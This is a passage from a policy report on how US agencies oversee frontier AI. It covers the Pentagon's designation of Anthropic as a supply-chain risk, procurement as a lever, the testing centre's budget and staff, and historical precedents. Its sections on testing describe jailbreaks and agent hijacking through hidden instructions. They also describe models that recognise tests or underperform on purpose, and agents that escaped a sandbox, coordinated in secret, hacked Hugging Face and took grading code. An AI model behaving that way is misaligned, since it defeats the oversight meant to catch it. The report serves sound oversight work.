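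In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet handle autonomous weapons reliably, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. If he is right about surveillance, a promise to obey the law would protect Americans less than it seems to.

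The department held that the military, not a supplier, decides how to fight. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The dispute was therefore mainly about who should have the final say. In January 2026 Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, which extended the dispute beyond Anthropic.

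Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. *Anthropic Designated a “Supply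 Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) noted that neither post cited any legal authority.

Agencies began cutting off Claude within hours, but the department kept negotiating. In a 2 March memorandum justifying the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael called Anthropic's risk level an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

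### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth's formal determination of 3 March used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law drafted in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the exclusion covers | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
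| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

The California judge, Rita Lin, suspended the section 3252 designation and the two February orders on 26 March while she considered the case. On 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend the section 4713 designation. It accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), but regarded the financial risk as "relatively contained".

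### The August ruling in California

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

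She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by not letting it respond before the ban. This mattered because Michael's main fear was mistaken. He had written that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. The department also tests each new version before using it. The government later dropped this claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

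That fear is more reasonable, because nobody can fully inspect a model's weights for hidden behaviour, and tests might miss it. Lin answered that the same is true of any AI supplier. A department that took the risk seriously would need rules on how all of its suppliers protect the training process, because excluding one company doesn't remove the risk from the others.

Lin held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He never explained why milder measures would not work, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, instead of from the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic.

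Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling also left the department free to pick another supplier by lawful means, MeriTalk reported. The Pentagon continued to label Anthropic a risk after the ruling, according to the OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026). It could do so because the section 4713 designation was still in force.

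### The September ruling in Washington

The appeals court upheld that designation a month later. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, found "ample support" for the department's view that using Claude posed a security risk covered by the law. The judges said courts owe the department more deference on such questions.

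The main legal dispute was over the verbs in Section 4713, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that the whole list implies bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean simply arranging or controlling something skilfully, so Anthropic's motive did not matter.

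Judge Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable. Many software licences restrict what the customer may do, so the ruling could apply well beyond AI.

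The two courts conflict less over the meaning of the statutes than CCIA, a technology trade group, suggests when it says they reached opposite conclusions. Section 3252 requires an "adversary" and ends its list of verbs with "subvert", which is harder to read as covering innocent conduct than "manipulate". The courts disagree more deeply about the government's motives. Anthropic made its free-speech and due-process arguments in both courts, and only Lin accepted them.

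On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. Anthropic also says that Hegseth skipped the notice that section 4713 normally requires, for which the department had relied on an exception for urgent threats. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive branch.

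### How much a developer could lose

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. If the Defense Department spent the full $200 million on its two-year agreement, the direct loss from cancelling it would be:

$200 million ÷ 2 = $100 million a year

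$17 billion × 4 = $68 billion a year

$100 million ÷ $68 billion ≈ 0.15 percent of revenue

This leaves out what agencies pay for Claude through other contractors, which has no public total. But even if total sales to the government were five times as large, they would be less than 1 percent of revenue. Price cuts and discounts alone reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, 24 times the $25 million a quarter that the agreement could bring in.

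The loss would be much larger if other companies had to drop Anthropic too. Anthropic told the district court in California that a full ban would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. That estimate appears to include direct sales. If it means $2 billion to $5 billion, the share of current annual revenue is:

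$2 billion ÷ $68 billion ≈ 3 percent

$5 billion ÷ $68 billion ≈ 7 percent

The threat was more serious when Hegseth made it. Nolan reports that revenue grew by about 144 percent in the second quarter, which implies first-quarter revenue of roughly $4.8 billion, or $19 billion a year. The same losses would have been about 10 to 26 percent of that annual revenue. The government's leverage over Anthropic shrank by more than two-thirds in six months because the company found so many other customers.

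Hegseth also had no legal basis for a full ban. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude for their other work. The section 4713 designation stayed in force through the spring and summer, yet Anthropic's revenue more than tripled. Revenue might have grown faster without the designation, but the narrower exclusion did not cripple the company.

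Business customers may still leave a supplier out of fear, even when no law requires them to. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts after the February announcements. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic warned investors that the government's actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

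Congress could make the indirect loss much larger. In section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act, it barred agencies from contracting with companies that use certain equipment from Huawei and other Chinese firms, even if the companies use it only to serve private customers. A similar law about unsafe AI models would make many large American companies choose between using a developer's models and keeping their federal contracts.

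### The case for governing through contracts

The government has clearer legal authority to set purchasing terms than to halt a model under most of the old statutes officials might use. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court recognised that the government, like a private business, can generally choose its suppliers and set the terms on which it buys. Even Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Defense Department "may choose its contractors" and "negotiate its contract terms". The company objected to the penalties that went beyond losing a customer.

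Purchasing could also set rules quickly. OMB could tell agencies to buy frontier models only from developers that secure their model weights to a stated standard, let outsiders test for dangerous capabilities, and report escapes. Agencies could start adding these requirements to contracts within months. Developers that have signed the September accord would find it hard to object to a contract that repeats their own promises, and the False Claims Act would give those promises some legal force.

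Presidents usually base government-wide purchasing conditions on a 1949 law that lets them set policies for economical and efficient purchasing, but courts have limited how they can use it. When President Biden used the law in 2021 to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19, several courts blocked the rule because it regulated public health more than purchasing. A developer could make the same objection to a clause about models it never sells to the government. Officials would have a good defense of a clause on the security of model weights, since a spy who steals or alters a model can harm the agencies that use it. A clause limiting how fast a developer automates its own research would be harder to defend.

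### Who escapes, and which way the pressure goes

A contract binds only companies that want to sell to the government. A developer that dislikes the terms can refuse them, and losing 0.15 percent of its revenue may not matter much to it. A company that publishes its model weights for anyone to download may have no federal contract to lose. The most dangerous model may be one that its developer uses only internally.

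The government depends on developers too. During the dispute, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model, and OMB worked on giving other agencies access. Gold's *'It feels like early COVID'* reported that Anthropic worked closely with the White House throughout the court fight, and that Trump said he no longer saw the company as a national security threat. Officials who need the best model to defend their networks can't credibly threaten to stop buying it for long.

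A buyer can also use its leverage to remove safeguards. The most forceful use of purchasing power over a frontier developer so far was the Pentagon's attempt to make Anthropic drop two limits on its model. Hegseth told Anthropic that his other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Competition for contracts can therefore reward the developer with the fewest objections.

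Supporters of the department can reply that a democracy should not let a company set military policy through its terms of service. This is a serious argument about who should control weapons, and it would justify buying from someone else, but it is no reason to make developers less careful in training or testing. A department could demand freedom to use a model for any lawful purpose and also require the developer to guard the weights, but the present documents mostly demand freedom of use.

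Contract terms also change with the administration. The next president could quickly replace OMB's memoranda, and a supplier that had spent heavily to meet one set of terms might then face opposite ones. CCIA's concern about uncertainty for contractors applies here too, since companies may hesitate to build special products for a buyer that can exclude them without notice.

### When federal buyers moved a market

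Federal purchasing has changed industries before. In 1962 the government bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American companies sold, mainly for missiles and the space programme. By 1968 its share had fallen to under 40 percent, and the average price had dropped from about $50 to just over $2. Early military orders paid for factories and reliability tests that later served other customers. But the government had that influence because it was almost the only customer, while developers of frontier models have hundreds of millions of other customers.

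A small government order can get a safety technology built and tested before it is compulsory. American carmakers had resisted airbags for years when GSA ordered about 5,000 Ford sedans with driver's airbags in the mid-1980s. The order was tiny for the industry, but it gave Ford a reason to build the cars and showed that the airbags worked on ordinary roads. Airbags became universal only after regulators and then Congress required them. An agency could similarly pay a developer to try out a costly security method, such as keeping model weights on hardware from which nobody can copy them.

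Energy Star is the more encouraging precedent for a government with a small share of the market. In 1993 President Clinton told agencies to buy computers, monitors and printers that met the programme's energy standard, mainly by switching to a low-power mode when idle. The government was the largest buyer but accounted for only a small share of sales. Manufacturers soon built the feature into most of their products, because it was cheap and a separate federal version would have cost more.

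Better protection for weights could spread in the same way if a developer trains its government and commercial models on the same machines, since securing those machines would protect both. Limits on use are much easier to vary between customers. Anthropic sold the military a separate version of Claude, called Claude Gov, with fewer restrictions than its public version.

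## Whether agencies have the staff, money and access to judge models

Before officials restrict a model or refuse to buy it, they need to know whether it is dangerous. In June 2026 the government restricted Fable 5 over a jailbreak, a way around its safeguards, yet Bailey reports that the same vulnerability existed in weaker models that had been public since October 2025. According to Axios, the government and the industry had no shared idea of how severe a jailbreak must be to justify action. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have proposed scoring jailbreaks by severity, as security specialists do with software flaws. The government would still need staff to check the scores that companies report.

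### What testers do with a model

Testers start with tasks that represent a real danger, such as breaking into a copy of a company's network. They connect the model to tools through a program called a scaffold. A model can do far more with a good scaffold than with a poor one, so testers have to try several before they know the model's limits. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, says testers must then read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it passed by trying every possible answer or failed because the question was faulty.

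CAISI (now officially CAISSI) runs the unclassified tests and the NSA runs the classified ones, while the Energy Department's laboratories contribute knowledge of weapons. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the laboratories and CAISI use classified data to test for chemical and biological risks. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. Few people outside government could write such tests or grade the answers.

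An agency's ability to judge a model depends heavily on the access its developer gives. Testers who use only the public version learn how well its safeguards work, but they may not learn what the model could do without them. For that they need a version with the safeguards removed. In classified tests, the model has to run on a secure network, because sending secret questions to a developer's ordinary servers would reveal them. The Defense Department has had few suitable chips on its own secure networks. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* reports that in 2025 the military's Central Command acquired 28 Nvidia H100 chips for classified work. Central Command's chief data officer knew of nobody else in the department with as much computing power of that kind. The NSA does not publish how much computing power it has.

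Some agencies that need access to a model may not get it. IFP reports that CISA, which helps defend hospitals and power companies, still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release.

CAISI has produced useful results with a small team. In November 2024, under its earlier name, it published the results of tests that it and its British counterpart had run on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release. The American testers got past the model's safeguards in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks. In January 2025 it published a study of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. The best existing attack worked 11 percent of the time, but the testers designed new attacks that raised the rate to 81 percent. A developer that had run only the old attacks would have thought its agent much safer than it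 was. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were about 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow such hidden instructions.

The center has since stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and in August Congress began asking why. Without published results, outsiders cannot find mistakes in the center's methods or in the NSA's classified tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors.

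### The testing center's budget

IFP puts CAISI's operating budget for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million. Congress appropriated up to $10 million, and the center had a further $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years:

$10 million + ($10 million ÷ 2) = $15 million

IFP estimates that the center needs $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan, or $26 million for a minimal version that runs basic tests. Besides judging models, the larger sum covers work on international standards and cooperation with industry. Developing and running tests would cost $38.3 million before computing, support staff and other overheads. Funding the center only to judge models could therefore cost much less than $84 million, but still several times its current budget.

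| Body | Money per year | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | About $15 million | 20 to 30 |
| CAISI with all its tasks funded (IFP's estimate) | $84 million | – |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million | More than 100 technical staff |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About $940 million | About 2,800 |

ABC News reported that CAISI's $10 million appropriation is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the total government budget. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because testing a model costs about the same whatever the size of the government.

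The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget comes to roughly $10 million for each of the about 94 working reactors it oversees, although part of it pays for work on fuel, waste and medical materials. Congress gives CAISI about $10 million for the whole frontier AI industry. Because the commission inspects and licenses and CAISI does not, the figures are a better guide to what full regulation might cost than to what testing alone would.

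CAISI's budget also understates what the government as a whole can do, since the NSA and the national laboratories are far larger. But those bodies know most about hacking and weapons, and no agency has traditionally specialized in models that evade their developers' control.

#### What Congress has done since

The president requested $27 million for CAISI in the fiscal 2027 budget, close to IFP's minimal version. IFP notes that officials prepared the request before the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5. On 25 June a House committee unanimously approved a bill to put the center into law and authorise $20 million a year through 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure.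 The bill would only authorise the spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

Congress has not settled the appropriations for fiscal year 2027. Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026) says the House proposal would cut about $160 million from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, leaving it around $1 billion. The Senate's version would give NIST $1.1 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which gives no separate figure for CAISI. The same bill would give $414.2 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which blocked Anthropic's models. That is about 40 times CAISI's present appropriation, though most of the bureau's work concerns physical goods.

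Since October, agencies have been running on stopgap funding, which generally holds them to the previous year's level. The two-year loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so CAISI may now have closer to $10 million than $15 million. The Commerce Department could make up the difference without Congress. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders could redirect about 70 percent of the agency's $1.1 billion main research account.

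### Why hiring is hard

IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000, including overheads, so $10 million would pay for about 28 people and leave nothing for computing. More money would help, but federal rules would still make it hard to hire the right people.

The America First Policy Institute, which generally supports the administration, blames agencies' staffing problems first on pay. In 2025 the top salary on the main federal pay scale was $195,200. Bonuses could raise the total to $250,600, while the median software engineer at AI companies earned over $500,000. The Office of Personnel Management can approve higher pay for a few critical positions.

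Ethics rules add to the cost of joining the government. Federal employees generally cannot work on matters that affect their own investments, so an engineer who leaves Anthropic to test its models would have to sell any Anthropic shares first. The rule makes sense, because the public would have little reason to trust a favourable result from a shareholder. But for someone who expects the shares to rise, selling them may cost more than taking the lower salary.

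Ordinary federal hiring is also slow because it requires formal rankings and set procedures. A direct-hire authority lets agencies skip most of these for technical AI jobs until 2028. This speeds up selection but does not make the jobs more attractive.

The government's largest recent effort to bring in technologists is the U.S. Tech Force, which places them in agencies for one or two years. It planned cohorts of 1,000 and received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, which suggests that many people would accept a lower salary for a while. But each agency pays its own fellows, and a center with $10 million can't afford many. Agencies can also borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Only the Defense Department has a similar exchange with private companies, and a developer's employees would have a conflict of interest if they tested a rival's model.

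Agencies have also lost staff. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that CISA cut about 1,000 employees, a third of its workforce, and then planned to hire more than 300. The administration hired a CAISI director in April 2026 and dismissed them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of NIST has since run the center alongside his main job.

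In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials, at least a tenth of its staff of 20 to 30, would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Two former officials told the Associated Press (carried by ABC News) that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings to please the industry. Others think the center will gain influence and perhaps money. Publishing the test results again would let outsiders judge which group is right.

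### Thirty days for each model

Under Executive Order 14409, the government gets at most 30 days with a covered model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. If six developers each submitted five models a year, the reviews would overlap:

6 × 5 × 30 days = 900 days of review a year

900 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.5 models under review at any time

With a staff of 25, CAISI could put about ten people on each review but would have nobody left to design new tests or study foreign models. Developers may submit fewer models than this estimate assumes, and testers can reuse much of their software. IFP expects a good set of tests to last for years, so the heaviest work comes at the start.

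Some questions about a model take more than 30 days to answer, however many staff an agency has. A written exam can show within hours whether a model can correctly answer questions about growing a virus, but researchers need volunteers, a laboratory and weeks of work to find out whether the model would enable a beginner to grow one. Officials reviewing a new model will therefore usually have to rely on the exam.

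The 30 days also begin late, when the developer may already have used the model internally for months. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that the government may not know what such models can do, and they suggest a quarterly survey under the Defense Production Act. The survey would tell officials which models to ask for, but they would still need the developer's agreement to test them.

### When a model recognises the test

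Models may be able to tell when they are being tested, a problem that has grown with their abilities and that more time and staff would not solve. Some tests measure what a model can do, while others measure what it tends to do, such as whether it breaks a rule to finish a job. The second kind assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. If it can tell the difference, a good result may show only how it behaves when it expects to be watched.

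In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reported that newer Claude models attacked less often in replays of the scenario, but also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate could mean that Anthropic made the newer models safer, or that they became better at spotting a test.

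The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases. In 100 such tests, only about four would show how the model acts when it voices no suspicion. Suppose it behaved well in all four. A model that misbehaved half the time when it suspected nothing would still produce that result fairly often:

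0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6 percent

Even those four cases are uncertain, because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning and may not mention that they suspect a test. However, a model that considers whether it is being tested may behave the same way whatever it concludes. The finding shows that good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it looks, but not that Mythos 5.2 is dangerous.

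Tests of ability have a related weakness, because a model might deliberately do badly. Testers can check for this by briefly training the model on similar tasks and seeing whether its score jumps. A worrying result is still informative in either kind of test. If a model breaks into a network during a test, it has that ability whether or not it recognized the test.

Officials could learn more from records of a model's ordinary work inside the company, where it is less likely to treat a task as a test. To see those records, officials would need much deeper access than a 30-day loan of the model provides.

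### Who investigated the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in what it believed was a sealed environment. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face. The most detailed public account of their behaviour came in August from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test.

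According to OpenAI's account, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, five agents built on other agents' work on 19 July to run commands on the company's research computers, change the evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code. The incident therefore involved OpenAI's security as well as Hugging Face's.

METR is a private organisation with no legal power to demand records, so it depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and OpenAI could have refused to invite anyone. State attorneys general did have that power, but California said its subpoenas produced mostly public material. METR learned much more than the states about what the agents did, probably because a company gives more to a researcher it has invited than to a prosecutor who may sue.

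The public federal response was mostly about policy. ABC News reports that after a series of such incidents, Trump asked companies in September to undertake "tremendous self-policing". *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged agencies to test more rigorously whether models can escape a sandbox, a sealed test environment. The detailed findings available to outsiders came from outside the federal agencies.

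Several agencies could have investigated the incident. The FBI investigates computer intrusions, and may have done so here without announcing it. But the main federal hacking law punishes people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally, and it is unclear whose intention counts when AI agents act without instructions. CISA can help a hacked company that asks. The Federal Trade Commission could have ordered OpenAI to answer written questions. None of them has the specific job of finding out why an AI system escaped, as federal investigators do for plane crashes.

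An agency with that job would also need qualified staff. If each of the 1,200 agents left 200 pages of records, investigators would have 240,000 pages to examine. They would have to use AI models to search the records and know when to distrust the models' summaries. CAISI probably has some people with those skills, but an investigation that large could occupy most of its staff for months.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

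In autumn 2026 two developers gave outsiders deeper access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Staff of four organisations |
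| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | The organisations publish independently |
| What the company can remove or delay | Narrow redactions | Confidential information, and it can request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Judged by its terms, Anthropic's arrangement with METR is stronger than OpenAI's arrangement, but OpenAI's involves more organisations, which may notice different things.

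These arrangements address several of the government's weaknesses. Nonprofits don't have to follow federal pay scales. Evaluators inside a company can see how it uses a model before release, and they can study records of real work rather than rely on tests that the model may detect. They can also notice a careless experiment before it causes harm. They may already be better placed than any federal official to judge internal deployment.

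Anthropic compared METR's staff to the bank examiners who work full-time inside large banks. But bank examiners work for regulators that have a legal right to inspect a bank's records and can order it to change its practices. METR can publish a warning, after which Anthropic decides how to respond. The public also depends on each company's willingness to keep the evaluators, and a company may become less willing after a damaging report.

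Qualified outsiders are also scarce. METR investigated OpenAI's agents and now has staff inside two of the leading developers. If it overlooks a type of danger, oversight of both companies could have the same gap. It also has to stay on good terms with them to keep its access.

Outside evaluators can replace some of the government's testing, but they still depend on government expertise. They usually lack the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous. And if they report a serious danger that the company disputes, officials have to decide who is right before using any power to restrict the model. The private verifiers proposed in several bills before Congress would create the same need for expertise within government.

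The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the government's testing standards for frontier models. These centers are run independently but work mainly for the government. They have secure buildings and cleared staff, don't depend on developers' money, and can pay more than the civil service. Agencies would still make the final decision. The federation's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new such center under the Commerce Department. Building it would take time, but officials could ask Anthropic and OpenAI now to let cleared federal staff read the embedded evaluators' reports without redactions. CAISI would need only a few good specialists to read them, and it could learn about internal models that no developer has yet submitted for testing.

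## How existing institutions handled gene splicing, encryption and cybersecurity

The United States has governed new technologies without a dedicated regulator before. In the 1970s the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's academic medical research, wrote safety rules for gene splicing that held up fairly well. In the 1990s officials used export licences to slow the spread of strong encryption, but those controls mostly collapsed. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up a board to investigate major hacks, but the board lasted less than three years.

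### Gene splicing and the power of the grant

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, means cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to the DNA of another. By 1973 biologists could put foreign genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people.

In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and other scientists doing gene splicing published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the dangers. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other spliced in DNA from animal viruses. Researchers appear to have kept to the pause, though nobody could have punished them for breaking it.

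In February 1975 scientists from many countries met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss how to handle the hazards of gene splicing. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, concluded that most work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk, but that scientists should keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. Nobody was yet making money from the technique, which had no practical application so far, according to the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975).

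NIH turned this approach into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed room with airlocks. They also called for weakened bacteria in riskier experiments, some of which required a strain in which no more than one bacterium in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. NIH banned a few kinds of experiment, including most work with more than ten litres of culture.

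NIH had no authority to regulate laboratories, but it could attach conditions to its grants. Universities that took NIH money had to set up biosafety committees and follow the agency's gene-splicing guidelines, or NIH could suspend their funding. The threat was credible because few academic biologists could work without federal money. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher in Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the required approvals, and he lost some of his federal grants.

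The main gap in the guidelines was that companies that took no federal money could legally ignore them. Several bills in 1977 would have extended the guidelines to everyone, but none passed. Most of the industry said it would comply anyway, and NIH set up a voluntary scheme for companies to register their projects. Eli Lilly asked NIH for permission to grow insulin-making bacteria in large tanks, although NIH could not have stopped it. Companies had reason to cooperate because they would later need the FDA to approve their drugs, and a scandal might have revived the bills in Congress. Some cities also acted, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, which in 1977 made the guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, including private ones.

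Nobody is known to have fallen ill because spliced bacteria escaped, but that is weaker evidence that the guidelines worked than it seems, because the research turned out to be much safer than people had feared. In one government experiment, scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, which almost never became infected. NIH relaxed the guidelines several times as such results came in, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. The agency could do this without asking Congress to amend a law, and supporters of guidelines and agreements want the same flexibility for AI.

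### Dividing biotechnology among existing agencies

By the 1980s, companies wanted to sell gene-spliced products and release modified organisms outdoors, but NIH had little legal power to supervise either activity. In June 1986, the White House science office published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. It held that existing laws were mostly adequate and that agencies should regulate a product based on its characteristics, regardless of how it was made. The FDA would handle food and drugs, the Agriculture Department plants that might be pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pesticides and some microbes.

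The regulation of gene splicing is the closest precedent for governing frontier AI through existing agencies, and it worked for many products. In 1982 the FDA approved insulin made by modified bacteria under ordinary drug law, in about five months. In 1986 the EPA fined a company that had tested modified bacteria on rooftop trees without permission.

Products that did not fit an old statute caused trouble for decades. The FDA reviewed a fast-growing salmon by treating its added DNA as an animal drug, and the company waited about 20 years for approval. In 2011 the Agriculture Department decided it had no authority over a herbicide-resistant grass, because the law covered plant pests and the developer had used no DNA from one. A similar grass made with a common bacterial method would have needed review. The framework was supposed to ignore how a developer made a product, but under the old statute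 the method determined whether the grass needed review.

The agencies also started with stronger powers than they have over AI. The FDA could already keep a drug off the market until it was satisfied, and the EPA could do the same with a pesticide. The framework only had to specify which agency would use which power. A similar document for general-purpose AI models could assign tasks to the Commerce Department and the NSA, but no agency has a comparable power to keep a model off the market.

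### Export licences for encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments had most of the expertise until 1976, when the researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to communicate securely. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) traces the disputes that followed. Police and intelligence agencies feared losing the ability to read messages, while companies needed encryption to do business online.

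No law stopped Americans from using strong encryption at home, so officials relied on export law. Until 1996 the State Department treated encryption software as a munition, and it generally allowed exports only with short keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. In January 1997 a student broke a 40-bit key, the usual limit for exports, in three and a half hours with about 250 university computers. With the same machines, a 56-bit key would have taken:

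2¹⁶ × 3.5 hours = 229,376 hours ≈ 26 years

Many companies sold versions with weaker encryption abroad, and some stayed out of foreign markets. In 2015, after the rule had ended, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the short keys that 1990s exporters had built in.

#### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise on encryption. Manufacturers could choose to install the Clipper chip in their telephones. The chip encrypted calls well, but the government would keep a copy of each chip's key and use it when it had legal authority to listen. The Justice Department ordered about 9,000 devices to create a market, an early attempt to set a standard through purchasing.

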